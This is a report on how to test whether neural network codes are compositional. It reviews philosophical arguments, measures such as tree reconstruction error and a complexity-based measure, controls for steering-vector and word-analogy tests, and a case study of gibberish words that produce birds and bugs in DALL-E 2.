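*Additivity* is the special case in which $G$ is addition. The medieval philosopher John Buridan held that a complex expression signifies the sum of what its non-logical terms signify. Pagin and Westerståhl object that "All A's are B's" and "All B's are A's" would then mean the same.

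The parts code has this problem as soon as a picture contains two objects. A red circle to the left of a blue square is coded as 10 + 1 + 20 + 2 = 33. A blue circle to the left of a red square is also 33, and so is a single green triangle. The sum loses the *binding*, or which colour belongs to which shape. One solution is to multiply the code of the left-hand object by 100 before adding, which gives 1122 for the first picture and 2112 for the second. The new rule is still compositional, because the result depends only on the parts and their arrangement, but the code is no longer a plain sum of its parts. A code can therefore fail a test of additivity and still be compositional.

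*Systematicity* means that a system that can handle some combinations can also handle their rearrangements. For example, people who understand "The rug is under the chair" also understand "The chair is under the rug". *Productivity* is the ability to handle an unlimited number of new combinations, including longer ones. A system with the parts code for single objects can be systematic but cannot be productive, because there are only 16 objects to code.

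Neither systematicity nor productivity guarantees compositionality. In chess notation, "Bb5" means that a bishop moves to the square b5, but the symbols don't specify which bishop or where it came from, so readers work that out from the earlier moves. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues, readers can therefore understand the notation systematically and productively even if the meaning of each line doesn't depend only on its own symbols.

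Tests of systematicity also vary in difficulty. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) uses three levels from the cognitive scientist Robert Hadley. A system is weakly systematic if it can handle familiar words in new combinations, as long as each word has already occurred in the same position. Quasi-systematicity extends this to sentences with embedded clauses. Strong systematicity requires the system to handle words in positions where they have never occurred before. The held-out colours and shapes test only the weakest level, because "red" is always in the colour position.

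### Wholes that contain their parts

The definition doesn't require the whole to contain its parts. In 1990 the philosopher Tim van Gelder distinguished two kinds of compositionality. In *concatenative* compositionality, the whole literally contains its parts, as the written phrase "red circle" contains the word "red". In *functional* compositionality, it need not contain them, but there are general and reliable procedures for building the whole from its parts and recovering the parts from the whole. For example, the sum 11 contains no separate 10, but anyone who knows the code for the parts can tell from the first digit that the object is red.

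Functional compositionality requires more than the formal definition does. If the four colours and the four shapes were both numbered 1 to 4, a red square and a blue circle could both add up to 3. The code would satisfy the definition because its rule is still addition, but nobody could recover the colour and shape from a sum of 3. Activations can have the same problem. In the three-feature example from Shi and colleagues, an activation with all three features at equal strength is the same as one with none.

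### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from systematicity

Van Gelder was responding to a dispute that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had started in 1988. Their target was connectionism, the view that the mind works like a neural network. They argued as follows:

1. Someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and thought in general is systematic in this way.
2. We can explain this if mental representations have parts, if each part contributes roughly the same content wherever it occurs, and if mental processes respond to how the parts are arranged.
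3. No rival explanation is plausible. A network without such parts could have one state for "John loves Mary" and an unrelated state for "Mary loves John", and nothing would stop it from having the first without the second.
4. So mental representations have such parts, and a network can explain thought only if it implements them.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky attacked the third premise. He showed how a network can use a rule called the tensor product to build a vector for a whole from vectors for its parts and their roles, so that later processing can respond to the structure. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that the parts aren't really present in such a vector, and so can't cause anything. They were demanding what van Gelder calls concatenative compositionality, while Smolensky had offered the functional kind. Their demand looks too strong. If a network reliably handles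 new arrangements of parts correctly because of how it built the whole, that explains its systematicity, whether or not the vector literally contains the parts.

The first premise is also less secure than the example suggests. Kent Johnson argued in 2004 that language is systematic only if its expressions fall into natural categories that don't overlap. People who understand "within an hour" and "without a watch" don't obviously understand "within a watch". Pagin and Westerståhl raise another problem, which Fodor himself recognised. When a recombination makes no sense to us, we conclude that it has no meaning, not that we fail to understand it, so no example could show that our understanding is not fully systematic.

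Vegner and colleagues stress that Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about representations, while most tests of AI models measure only behaviour. SCAN, for example, asks a network to turn commands such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice" into sequences of actions, including combinations it has never seen. Later work found that simple modelling tricks do well on SCAN without structured representations. Success on unseen combinations is therefore evidence of reusable parts only to the extent that nothing simpler would have produced it.

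### Evans's generality constraint

Gareth Evans reached a similar conclusion in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) without any theory of mental machinery. His *generality constraint* sets a condition on having thoughts at all:

1. To think that *a* is F is to use two abilities, the ability to think of *a* and the ability to think of something as being F.
2. Each is a general ability, which the thinker can also use in other thoughts.
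3. So someone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also think that *a* is G and that *b* is F.

Evans would deny that a supposed thinker had the concept of being happy if it could think of John as happy and of Harry as sad, but not of Harry as happy. The test in this report is very similar, in that a code for "red" that worked for squares but not for circles would not be a concept of red.

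Evans held that the structure of thought lies in these abilities, and he didn't require a separate mental symbol for each. A network with only functional compositionality could therefore meet his constraint, though Fodor and McLaughlin would reject the network.

The main dispute is over which recombinations count. Evans limited the constraint to combinations that make sense, so a thinker need not be able to think that Julius Caesar is a prime number. Elisabeth Camp argued in 2004 that this limit is a mistake. We can draw inferences from absurd sentences and understand some of them as metaphors, so we can evidently think the thoughts they express. In *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009), however, she argued that a thinker can have concepts without being able to entertain every recombination. It must be able to entertain many of them, and to do so when the things they are about aren't present.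 On this view, animals could have concepts that combine only within a narrow domain.

Camp's later standard is the more useful one for codes. Whether a code is a lookup artifact depends on the set $T$ of settings in which its label implies it should work. A code labelled "red" should work with any shape the system can represent, but we would learn little from its failure with "Tuesday". Johnson's examples suggest that it will sometimes be hard to say where $T$ ends, so researchers should state $T$ before they run the test.

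### Tree reconstruction error

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, measures how well a chosen rule of combination fits, rather than asking whether a suitable rule exists. His measure, *tree reconstruction error*, requires a description of each input as a tree of parts, such as ⟨red, circle⟩. The researcher chooses the rule and a measure of distance between codes. A program then searches for the part codes that, when combined by the rule, come closest to the system's actual codes. The error is the average distance between these combined codes and the actual ones.

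With addition as the rule and squared difference as the distance, the error is 0 for the parts code and 79 for the lookup code. Using one number for all 16 combinations would give an error of about 126. The drop from 126 to 79 need not indicate partial compositionality, because eight adjustable parts can fit a good deal of noise. Averaged over every possible shuffle of the 16 numbers, the error is about 76. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) corrects for this by dividing the error by the error for randomly assigned attributes. On a scale like this, the parts code scores 0 and the lookup code scores about 1.

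Testing on held-out combinations shows the noise more directly. When we fit the parts to the 12 known entries of the lookup code, the average squared error is 45 on those 12 and 338 on the four held out. Always guessing the average of the known entries would give 190 on the held-out four, so the fitted parts predict them worse than a constant guess does.

The researcher has to choose the kind of rule in advance, because Andreas proves that if every input has its own description and the rule can be any function, some rule always reduces the error to zero. This is the triviality result again, and Sutter and colleagues found something similar with patching, where sufficiently complicated maps succeed even on random networks. When researchers already have codes for the parts, they only have to fit the rule. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) takes a language model's own representations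 of the two halves of a phrase and finds the rule that best predicts the model's representation of the whole phrase.

Andreas's measure partly matches human judgement when applied to word vectors, with addition as the rule for combining them. Two-word phrases that people rate as more compositional tend to have lower error (a correlation of −0.34). "Application form" and "polo shirt" have some of the lowest errors, and "lip service" and "nest egg" have some of the highest.

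But a code can have a low error and still perform badly. Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks in which a speaker invented a code to describe two coloured shapes to a listener, with a third of the possible pairs of objects held out. Codes with lower error lost less of their performance on held-out pairs, but they also tended to perform worse overall. Many of them were trivial, such as a code that used the same message whatever the speaker saw. A constant code always has zero error, because identical parts can reproduce it exactly. A code could also do well on held-out pairs without a low error. Two of the codes had errors of 4.30 and 2.96, and their listeners earned almost the same reward on held-out pairs, 0.61 and 0.59 respectively.

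### A short rule over parts

Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, propose a measure on which constant codes score badly. They use *Kolmogorov complexity*, written $K$, which is the length of the shortest program that produces something. Let $Z$ be a collection of representations, such as a network's activations on many inputs. The program first describes each item in $Z$ with a "sentence" of discrete symbols, and then uses a rule $f$ to turn the sentences into representations. If $W$ is the set of sentences in the shortest such program, the compositionality of $Z$ is

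$$C(Z) = \frac{K(Z)}{K(Z \mid W)} = \frac{K(W) + K(f) + K(Z \mid W, f)}{K(f) + K(Z \mid W, f)}$$

Here $K(W)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the sentences, including the language they are written in, $K(f)$ is the number needed to describe the rule, and $K(Z \mid W, f)$ is the number needed to correct the rule's errors. The ratio is high when the representations can express many different things but a short rule can still reproduce them from their parts.

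We can estimate this ratio for the colours and shapes. Naming one of four colours and one of four shapes takes 4 bits, so the 16 sentences take 64 bits. If each stored number takes 8 bits and we ignore the short instruction to add, the parts code stores 8 numbers, or 64 bits, and its ratio is (64 + 64) / 64 = 2. The lookup code stores 16 numbers, or 128 bits, and its ratio is (64 + 128) / 128 = 1.5. The difference is small here, but with $n$ attributes of $k$ values each, the lookup table grows as $k^n$ while the list of parts grows as $n \cdot k$. For five attributes of ten values each, with every combination listed once and 17 bits per stored number (enough to keep 100,000 codes distinct), the ratio is about 2,000 for the parts code and about 2 for the lookup code.

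The measure also deals with several of the earlier difficulties. A constant code scores low because it gives sentences almost nothing to describe. A rule with a few exceptions, such as English with two sentence meanings swapped, needs a slightly longer program, so it is slightly less compositional. Nobody has to supply the parts, because they are whichever symbols give the shortest program. Elmoznino and colleagues also define a version for cases where the sentences are given, such as when researchers already know each picture's colour and shape.

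However, no procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so researchers have to estimate it. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, which could easily outweigh the difference between 1.5 and 2. More importantly for AI models, representations that vary smoothly score low on this measure, because discrete symbols can only approximate them. Steering directions and SAE features vary continuously in strength, so they might combine in a perfectly regular way and still score low. Elmoznino and colleagues think a similar definition is possible for continuous parts, but theirs covers only discrete ones.

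## Does composing show that a code is real?

Suppose someone finds a code for "red" in an image generator, pairs it with shapes that played no part in finding it, and gets red triangles and red stars. The argument that this code is a real representation goes like this:

1. A stored response has its effect only in the cases where the model stored it.
2. The code also has its effect in held-out combinations.
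3. So the code makes a stable contribution of its own.
4. A code that makes a stable contribution of its own is a real representation.
5. So this code is a real representation.

The premise about stored responses is true of a table but only roughly true of a network. Networks usually give similar outputs for similar activations, so a stored response can spread to nearby cases. The hidden unit that stores the response to "The keys to the cabinet" might also become active after "The keys to the cupboard" and favour "are" there. Success on held-out combinations is therefore stronger evidence when there are many of them and they differ a lot from the known ones. If a network learns 46 of the 100,000 combinations of five attributes and gets the other 99,954 right, similarity to stored cases is not a plausible explanation for its success.

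### Is the combination new to the model?

A combination that wasn't used to fit a code can still have appeared in the model's training data. A researcher might fit a steering direction for formality on emails and then test it on recipes, but the training data probably included formal recipes. The model could have one stored response for formal emails and another for formal recipes, and the direction might trigger both even if the model has no general representation of formality.

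Even when researchers control the training data, holding out sentences at random does not ensure that the test puts words in new positions. Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, examined a network that St. John and McClelland had trained to work out who did what to whom. Ten nouns and ten verbs, with each verb in the active or the passive, gave 2,000 possible sentences. The network trained on 1,750 of them and interpreted 97% of the other 250 correctly. But each noun fills each position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences. Training would have missed a noun in some position only if all 200 of those sentences were among the 250 held out, which is extremely unlikely if the choice was random. The training data almost certainly included every word in every position, so the score is evidence only of weak systematicity, the ability to interpret new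 sentences whose words all appear in positions they occupied in training.

People do better than this. In Hadley's example, a child at the zoo learns the word "otter" when her mother points at one, and soon says "this otter is chasing the other one", though she has never heard the word used as the subject of a sentence.

Vegner and colleagues find a similar weakness in the easiest version of SCAN, which tests whether models can turn commands into actions. Even with 98% of the training commands withheld, test commands without a conjunction had appeared in training eight times on average. For models trained on huge collections of text, outsiders usually can't check whether test items appeared in training, and Vegner and colleagues suggest limiting claims of strong systematicity to models that researchers train themselves.

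That seems too strict for testing codes, because there are two ways to get combinations that are probably new to the model. One is to check training data that is public. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, counted which adjectives occur with which nouns in LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned images. Most pairs never occurred, and even plausible ones such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" were rare or absent. The other way is to use a code that didn't exist during training, such as a trained new word or a gibberish string. The model can't have stored responses to such a code in combination with others, although it may have stored responses to the smaller tokens inside a string.

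### In a linear system, every vector composes

Genuine novelty still doesn't establish that the code is special. Suppose that some output of a model, such as the score of the word "bird", depends on the activation $h$ in the simplest possible way:

$$r(h) = c + w \cdot h$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $w$ is a fixed list of weights. Adding a vector $u$ to the activation changes the output by

$$r(h+u) - r(h) = w \cdot u$$

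and adding a second vector $v$ as well changes it by

$$r(h+u+v) - r(h) = w \cdot (u+v) = w \cdot u + w \cdot v$$

The joint effect is exactly the sum of the separate effects. Neither effect depends on $h$, so each vector makes the same contribution in every context. The derivation holds regardless of where $u$ and $v$ came from.

The toy activation $(8, 6)$ from earlier, with $c = 3$ and $w = (2, -1)$, gives an output of 13. Adding the "formal" direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ raises the output by 0.4, and adding a random vector, $(-0.3, 0.7)$, lowers it by 1.3. Adding both lowers it by 0.9, to 12.1, which is the sum of the two separate effects. The random vector therefore passes a test of composition on a new combination, and it would also pass when combined with any other vector.

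Real models are not linear, but they can look linear when the pushes are weak. If the output varies smoothly with the activation, the joint effect of two small pushes is the sum of their separate effects plus an interaction roughly proportional to the product of their strengths. Reducing both pushes to a tenth of their strength reduces the separate effects to about a tenth but the interaction to about a hundredth. With weak enough steering, the effects of any two vectors will therefore look additive. The test has to use strengths at which the codes produce the behaviour they were labelled for.

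Additivity also needs a baseline. In a space of 3,000 dimensions, a random vector's component along any given $w$ is typically only about 2% of the vector's length, so the vector composes perfectly while having almost no effect. Comparing a strong code with such a vector shows only that the code has a larger effect. A better test is whether the real codes combine more predictably than random vectors whose separate effects are about as large, or than a rotated copy of a whole set of features.

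A linear system can't handle combinations in which a code's effect should depend on its role. Phillips (1994), in *Connectionism and Systematicity*, proved a version of this for networks that add up their inputs. Suppose a unit should be active whenever the answer to a question is "Mary". It adds a number for the sentence to a number for the question, and is active if the total is above zero. After "Mary loves John", it should be active for "Who loves?" but not for "Who is loved?", so the number for "Who loves?" must be the larger of the two. After "John loves Mary", it should do the opposite, so the number for "Who loves?" must be the smaller. No choice of numbers meets both conditions. The proof doesn't apply to networks that multiply such quantities, as language models do in their attention layers. Swapping roles is therefore one of the few tests where a vector's success can't be explained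 by vector addition alone.

### When something else gives the right answer

A held-out combination can also produce the right result even when the code contributes little. Vegner and colleagues describe an example from animal psychology, in which an animal sees two matching shapes and must choose another matching pair over a mismatched one. Some species succeed, apparently by grasping the relation "same", but later experiments showed that certain animals were responding only to how much variety each set of items contained. With codes, the result might come from familiar syntax around the code or from smaller meaningful parts inside it, or the combination might have been likely anyway.

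Word analogies are the classic case. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, tested analogies using word vectors from a language model trained on broadcast news. To complete "see is to saw as return is to ...", they subtracted the vector for "see" from the vector for "saw", added this difference, or *offset*, to the vector for "return", and looked for the word with the nearest vector. They wrote 8,000 such questions about word forms. Their best vectors got 39.6% right, while guessing would get far less than 1%. Success on new pairs looks like strong evidence that the offset stands for the past tense.

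Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, asked how much of such a score comes from the offset. Most studies exclude the three words in the question from the possible answers. When Linzen included them, the nearest word was the starting word ("return" in this example) 93% of the time and the second word of the example pair ("saw") another 5% of the time. The offset was usually too small to move the vector to a new word.

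Linzen then compared the standard method with simpler ones on a widely used set of 14 kinds of analogy. With one set of vectors, the standard method got 60% right on average. Ignoring the offset and choosing the nearest neighbour of the starting word got about 24%. For plurals, the nearest neighbour alone got 70%, because "bananas" is close to "banana" anyway. Even subtracting the offset instead of adding it got 45% of the plurals right.

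The baseline also changed which vectors looked best. The set with the lowest raw score, 53%, had a nearest-neighbour score of only about 11%, so it offered the most evidence for consistent offsets. If the offset produces the answers, reversing the questions should make no difference, because the reversed question uses the same offset in the opposite direction. But accuracy dropped from 90% to 53% for well-known capitals and from 69% to 17% for American cities and their states. The drop for cities may have another cause, because many cities share a state and their offsets can't all be the same.

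Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, repeated the analysis with 98,000 questions about 40 relations. Accuracy fell as the correct answer got farther from the starting word. Accuracy was 59% for inflections such as "student" and "students", 26% for facts such as capitals, and 8% for derived words such as "home" and "homeless". A 2025 review, *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, notes that other offset-based methods depend on distance in the same way.

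Word vectors may still have regular structure. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) traces the problem to offsets that are not similar enough for the arithmetic, and warns against concluding that there are no regularities. Rogers and colleagues also cite work in which a trained classifier recovered relations that the offsets had missed. In Linzen's comparison, the offset still accounted for about 36 of the 60 percentage points. A code's success rate on held-out combinations similarly means little until we know the rate without the code, or with the code reversed.

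An average score can hide a network's failure on one part of a combination. Uselis and colleagues trained image networks to name two attributes of a picture, such as a digit and its colour. Each attribute had three values, and in training each value appeared with only two of the other attribute's three values. The networks were almost perfect on the combinations they had seen. On the unseen combinations, digit accuracy fell by about 78%, but in every set of pictures, accuracy on at least one attribute fell by only 3% to 17%. Averaging over both attributes would make a network look moderately good at combining them when it could reliably recognise only one.

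### From a stable contribution to a representation

Even if all of this is ruled out, a stable contribution doesn't show that a code is a real representation. The random vector in the linear system makes a perfectly stable contribution and represents nothing. Gao and colleagues' steering directions consistently pushed the model towards an answer letter, even though they were labelled as representing a meaning. Both cases involve inserting a code from outside and observing the effect. On Harding's criteria, we also need to know whether the model produces the code by itself when the property is present, and whether it uses the information.

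The best evidence connecting composition with what networks produce by themselves is from Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They trained networks from scratch on artificial tasks whose parts were known exactly. Each part is a grid of weights $\Theta_k$. A task selects a few parts, gives each a strength $z_k$ between 0.5 and 1, and defines the correct output for an input $x$ as

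$$f(x) = \Omega \, \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k z_k \Theta_k x\Big)$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and $\Omega$ is a fixed grid of weights that all tasks share. The network receives $x$ and a description of the task, but never the weights, and has to produce the output. It trains on some combinations of parts and takes the test on others. Because of the ReLU, the output for two parts together is generally not the sum of their separate outputs, so the network can't pass just by adding.

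Redhardt and colleagues described the tasks in six ways. In the one used below, each task combines up to three of 16 parts. They also trained a linear decoder, a simple probe, to read the strength of each part from the network's third layer. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Scale leads to compositional generalization* (2025), they fitted it on the training tasks and scored it on the held-out ones. All the scores are $R^2$ values, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

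| Task description | Parts read from the description | Parts read from the third layer | Output on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of strengths | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| The same list, randomly rotated | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Instruction in words | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| List scrambled by a reversible network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| List with its intervals shuffled | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
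| Worked examples | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The last row is the most striking because a linear decoder can't find the parts in the worked examples but finds them in the network's activations, so the network must have computed them. Across networks of different sizes, the decoder's score accounted for 84 to 93% of the variation in performance on held-out tasks, depending on the description. With the plain list, the parts are easy to read from the input, yet networks that failed on new tasks had lost this information by their deeper layers. Receiving the parts was therefore not enough, and networks that succeeded tended to keep them in a simple form.

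This study avoids most of the objections raised so far, because the training data is known, addition doesn't give the right outputs, and the networks produce the codes themselves. Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a network can approximate any such family of tasks with a number of neurons that grows in proportion to the number of parts, while storing every task separately would require exponentially many. This supports the premise about stored responses, because storage becomes a worse explanation as the number of combinations grows.

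The randomly rotated list worked as well as the original, though, so composing doesn't single out one set of directions as the network's true vocabulary. The parts are summed, and order doesn't affect a sum, so the study doesn't test swapped roles. It also shows only a correlation between decoding and success. Vegner and colleagues describe a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) whose activations also contained the parts of each task in readable form. The transformer still failed on new combinations until researchers added a second network that received the decoded parts as input.

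The evidence from image generators is weaker. Redhardt and colleagues gave four generators captions such as "A panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt", had another model judge the pictures, and tried to read the parts of each caption from the generators' activations. They avoided layers that receive the caption directly, because reading the parts there would be trivial. Across 27 kinds of caption, how well they could read the parts accounted for 49 to 76% of the variation in the generators' success. But nobody knows which combinations were new to these generators, and harder captions might lower both scores without one causing the other.

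### Which combinations the network has seen

Scale was not enough in either study. Uselis and colleagues gave their networks four times as many pictures of the same combinations, and accuracy on new combinations still fell by 60 to 80%. Training on more combinations helped much more. When training covered between a quarter and three quarters of the combinations, a linear probe could read each attribute perfectly, but accuracy on unseen combinations was only 60 to 80%. Above three quarters, the activation for each picture became close to a sum of vectors, one for each attribute, and accuracy passed 90% on most sets of pictures.

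Uselis and colleagues could read the parts before the networks could combine them, which seems to conflict with Redhardt and colleagues' result, but the two studies used different probes. Uselis and colleagues deliberately trained theirs on all combinations, including those the network hadn't seen, whereas Redhardt and colleagues' decoder had to work on held-out tasks. A probe that reads "red" correctly in combinations it wasn't trained on has already passed a small test of composition, so it is better evidence of a reusable code.

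Which combinations appear in training also matters. Take the parts code, in which a red circle is 10 + 1. Suppose a network sees red and blue only with circles and squares, and green and yellow only with triangles and stars. We could add 5 to the numbers for red and blue and subtract 5 from those for circle and square, and every sum the network has seen would stay the same. But a red triangle would now be 18 instead of 13. More examples of the same eight combinations can't show which of the two numbers is right. Redhardt and colleagues prove that their tasks have the same problem whenever training splits the parts into groups that never mix, and their networks did worse when trained this way.

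### Controls for a fair test

Composing is best treated as evidence whose strength depends on how often a code would pass without being a representation. Suppose that real representations pass a certain test 90% of the time. If matched random codes pass it 40% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that the code is real by 0.9 / 0.4, or 2.25, taking the random codes as a stand-in for artifacts. If they pass only 3% of the time, it multiplies the odds by 30. Six controls help to lower the rate of undeserved passes:

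1. Use held-out pairs and, where the training data is open to search, check that they are absent from that too. The known pairs should also link the parts together, unlike the split groups of colours and shapes.
2. Swap the roles. If a code means "red", moving it from the circle to the square should change which object is red. A code that just makes the whole picture redder would fail.
3. Include unlikely pairings. A bird in a tree may appear because trees often contain birds, but a bird in a washing machine probably needs a contribution from the code. Vegner and colleagues give an example of how ordinary cases can mislead. A network trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan predicted turns very well, but its implicit map contained impossible roads, and it produced far fewer valid routes when forced to take a detour.
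4. Try negation. Subtracting a steering direction should reduce the behaviour that adding it increases. Linzen's reversed offsets for plurals are a warning here, since they still got 45% right. For a code in text, one can put "no" or "without" in front of it and compare the result with an ordinary word for the same thing, because some models handle negation badly even with real words.
5. Run matched random codes through the same test. They should have separate effects of similar size and, if a search produced the code, come from an equally long search. Otherwise the comparison may only measure how hard someone looked.
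6. Fix the prediction in advance. It should state the expected result for each part, the strengths, the rule of combination and what counts as failure. Anyone who chooses the rule after seeing the results can always find one that fits. Uselis and colleagues chose the best version of each network by its score on the test combinations, which was reasonable because they wanted to give the networks every chance and many still failed. For a code that passes, the same generosity would undermine the result, so researchers should choose strengths and settings on a separate set of pairs.

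## Gibberish words in an image generator

When OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2 in 2022, it could draw a convincing bird, but if a caption asked for writing, the picture usually contained letters in no recognisable language. Daras and Dimakis requested a picture with the caption "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles", and it contained the strings "Vicootes" and "Apoploe vesrreaitais". When they entered these as captions, the first produced vegetables and the second produced birds, so they suggested that the farmers were discussing birds that get at the vegetables. The farmer example also led them to "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", which produced bugs. A caption about two whales talking about food yielded text that read roughly "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea", and entering that produced seafood.

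The story about the farmers shouldn't count for much, because farmers might talk about almost anything, and rain or tractors would have fitted too. In a Twitter thread, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach (2022) accepted that the string produces birds but called its connection to the writing in the pictures spurious. He argued that the generator pieces letters together too coarsely to spell, so it produces different "secret words" every time. That seems a fair objection to the idea of a hidden vocabulary, but it matters less for the test of composition, since a string found by luck could still behave like a word.

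### Birds eating bugs

Daras and Dimakis combined the gibberish phrases in the prompt "Apoploe vesrreaitais eating Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons". Some but not all of the pictures showed birds eating bugs, and Daras and Dimakis don't report how many did.

They also put the bird string into captions that asked for different styles, such as a cartoon. The string usually still produced birds, but sometimes it produced flying insects. Daras and Dimakis point out that "something that flies" held across the styles, so the string passed the test under that label, though it sometimes failed under the label "bird". The new captions gave some evidence about what the string stands for that the first pictures of birds could not have given.

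The bug string was weaker even when used alone. About half of its pictures showed bugs, and most of the rest showed other animals. Daras and Dimakis also say that robust strings are hard to find and took a lot of experimentation, so they found these two after trying an unknown number of others.

### The critics

Other researchers soon tried the strings. According to Vice's *Image Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don't Understand*, Benjamin Hilton added "3D render" to a prompt associated with bugs and got sea creatures and rocks. A style instruction should not change the subject, as it would not in "a beetle, 3D render", so the label "bug" clearly fails here. Hilton first guessed that the original effect was random chance. Vice nevertheless reported that the bird string always produces birds, a stronger claim than Daras and Dimakis had made.

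An article in The Conversation, published about a week after the claim, added that DALL-E 2 can't reply that it doesn't understand and draws something for every caption, however meaningless. The article also warned that people had picked the pictures they shared from many others, and that separate gibberish words don't necessarily combine into a coherent picture the way words of a language would.

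Because an image generator must always produce an image, it may also have default images that it produces for prompts it can't interpret. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) studies these defaults with prompts that include altered words like "tractoajrte". If birds were a default of DALL-E 2, many unrelated strings should produce them. Daras and Dimakis say that their unsuccessful strings gave random images, which is weak evidence against this explanation, but they don't report how often those images showed birds.

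### Where the birds may come from

Daras and Dimakis conjectured that the string's vector lies close to the one for "bird". If so, the string is an adversarial example for CLIP, the network that turns DALL-E 2's captions into vectors. An adversarial example is an input that a network treats in a way no person would expect. Daras and Dimakis could not measure the distance between the vectors because they could only send captions to the system and look at the pictures. Their conjecture also does not explain why this string's vector would be close to the one for "bird".

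Millière's subword account offers a reason:

1. "Apoploe" contains the pieces "apo" and "plo", which begin the Latin names for the swifts (Apodidae) and the weavers (Ploceidae).
2. Captions in the training data that contain these names probably came with pictures of birds, so CLIP could have learned to associate the pieces with birds.
3. The made-up word puts the two pieces side by side, and together they may be enough to push the picture towards birds.

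The account is compatible with the conjecture about adversarial examples, because shared pieces could bring the vectors together. It also fits an observation in The Conversation that removing single letters from the gibberish spoils the pictures in specific ways, since deleting a letter changes how the software splits the word. But many words unrelated to birds also begin with "apo", even if the more common ones have their own tokens, so two family names are not enough to support the second step.

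Millière built new words from pieces of real ones. "Uccoisegeljaros" combines parts of the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds (*uccelli*, *oiseaux*, *Vögel* and *pájaros*), and DALL-E 2 drew birds for it. The method also worked for rabbits, cliffs and aeroplanes, in samples that Millière did not hand-pick. This is much better evidence than the original string, because Millière predicted what the pictures would show before seeing them.

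Tokens may not be the right unit, though. Millière also cut the four words at arbitrary places, ignoring CLIP's token boundaries, and the resulting "voiscellpajaraux" and "oisvogajaro" worked just as well. The general look of a word seems to matter too. Invented Latin species names reliably produced images of plants or animals, and "flyosus wingensis" produced flying insects. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" could pass for a two-part species name at a glance, so it may produce birds partly because of how the whole string looks, and not only because it contains "apo" and "plo".

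Some of the words failed on DALL-E mini, a smaller generator with different training data and a different way of cutting up text:

| Made-up word | Intended meaning | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| farpapmaripterling | butterfly | butterflies | mushrooms |
| maripofarterling | butterfly | butterflies | butterflies |
| voiscellpajaraux | bird | birds | houses |
| eidelucertlagarzard | lizard | lizards | houses |

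The two butterfly words share most of their pieces in a different order, yet one of them produced mushrooms. This would be hard to explain if each piece made the same contribution wherever it appeared in a word. The houses looked French, and Millière suggests they may be a response to the French look of the words. Whatever the reason, a claim that one of these strings means "lizard" applies to only one generator.

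### What did the composing?

Millière put the made-up words into English sentences "with some success". Examples include "An eidelucertlagarzard eating a maripofarterling", for a lizard eating a butterfly, and "A farpapmaripterling lands on a feuerpompbomber", for a butterfly landing on a firefighter. As with the birds and bugs, the evidence is a set of pictures, with no count of how often the prompts worked.

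When such a sentence works, the cause could be the whole string, the pieces inside it, or the English around it. CLIP's training data may have included many captions that use "lagarto" or "lézard" with all sorts of verbs, so a word made from them may inherit combinations that the model had already learned. A new code is not supposed to have that advantage. One could test whether the pieces explain the bird string by entering "Apoplo" alone, then the rest of the string, then the same pieces shuffled. Neither paper reports doing so.

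As for the English verb, it's possible that "eating" did nothing. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the bird string puts a bird in 90% of pictures whatever else the caption contains, that the bug string puts a bug in 50%, and that neither affects the other. Then both animals appear in

$$0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$$

of the pictures. Suppose also that when a picture has both, it shows the bird eating the bug 60% of the time, simply because pictures with birds and insects often do. That gives 27% of all pictures. In a batch of ten, the chance of at least one bird eating a bug is $1 - 0.73^{10}$, or about 96%. With these rates, a generator that ignored the verb would nearly always produce what Daras and Dimakis reported, with some pictures right and others wrong.

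Independent effects of this kind would still be a weak form of composition, because each string would keep its effect in a caption where nobody had tried it before, which a lookup artifact doesn't do. But the 45% figure wouldn't show that the generator had combined the strings into a sentence.

An image generator can draw two concepts together even when its input is not a sentence. In *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024) took pairs of captions such as "a photo of a calf" and "a photo of a cave", and gave the generator Stable Diffusion the midpoint between their two embeddings. For 62% of the pairs, an automatic check detected both concepts in at least two pictures in ten. The input didn't specify how the calf and cave were related, but the generator could draw a calf in a cave, presumably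 because that is a natural way to show them together, and there is an equally natural way to show a bird and a bug together.

Birds eat insects, so "Apoploe vesrreaitais eating" followed by any nonsense might produce bugs, even without the bug string. If random strings in that place gave bugs in 45% of pictures and the bug string gave them in 50%, one would need about 1,600 pictures from each caption for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A caption about something rarely pictured with bugs, such as a grand piano, would require far fewer pictures. If bugs appeared with the piano in 5% of pictures with random strings and 50% with the bug string, twenty pictures from each caption would be enough.

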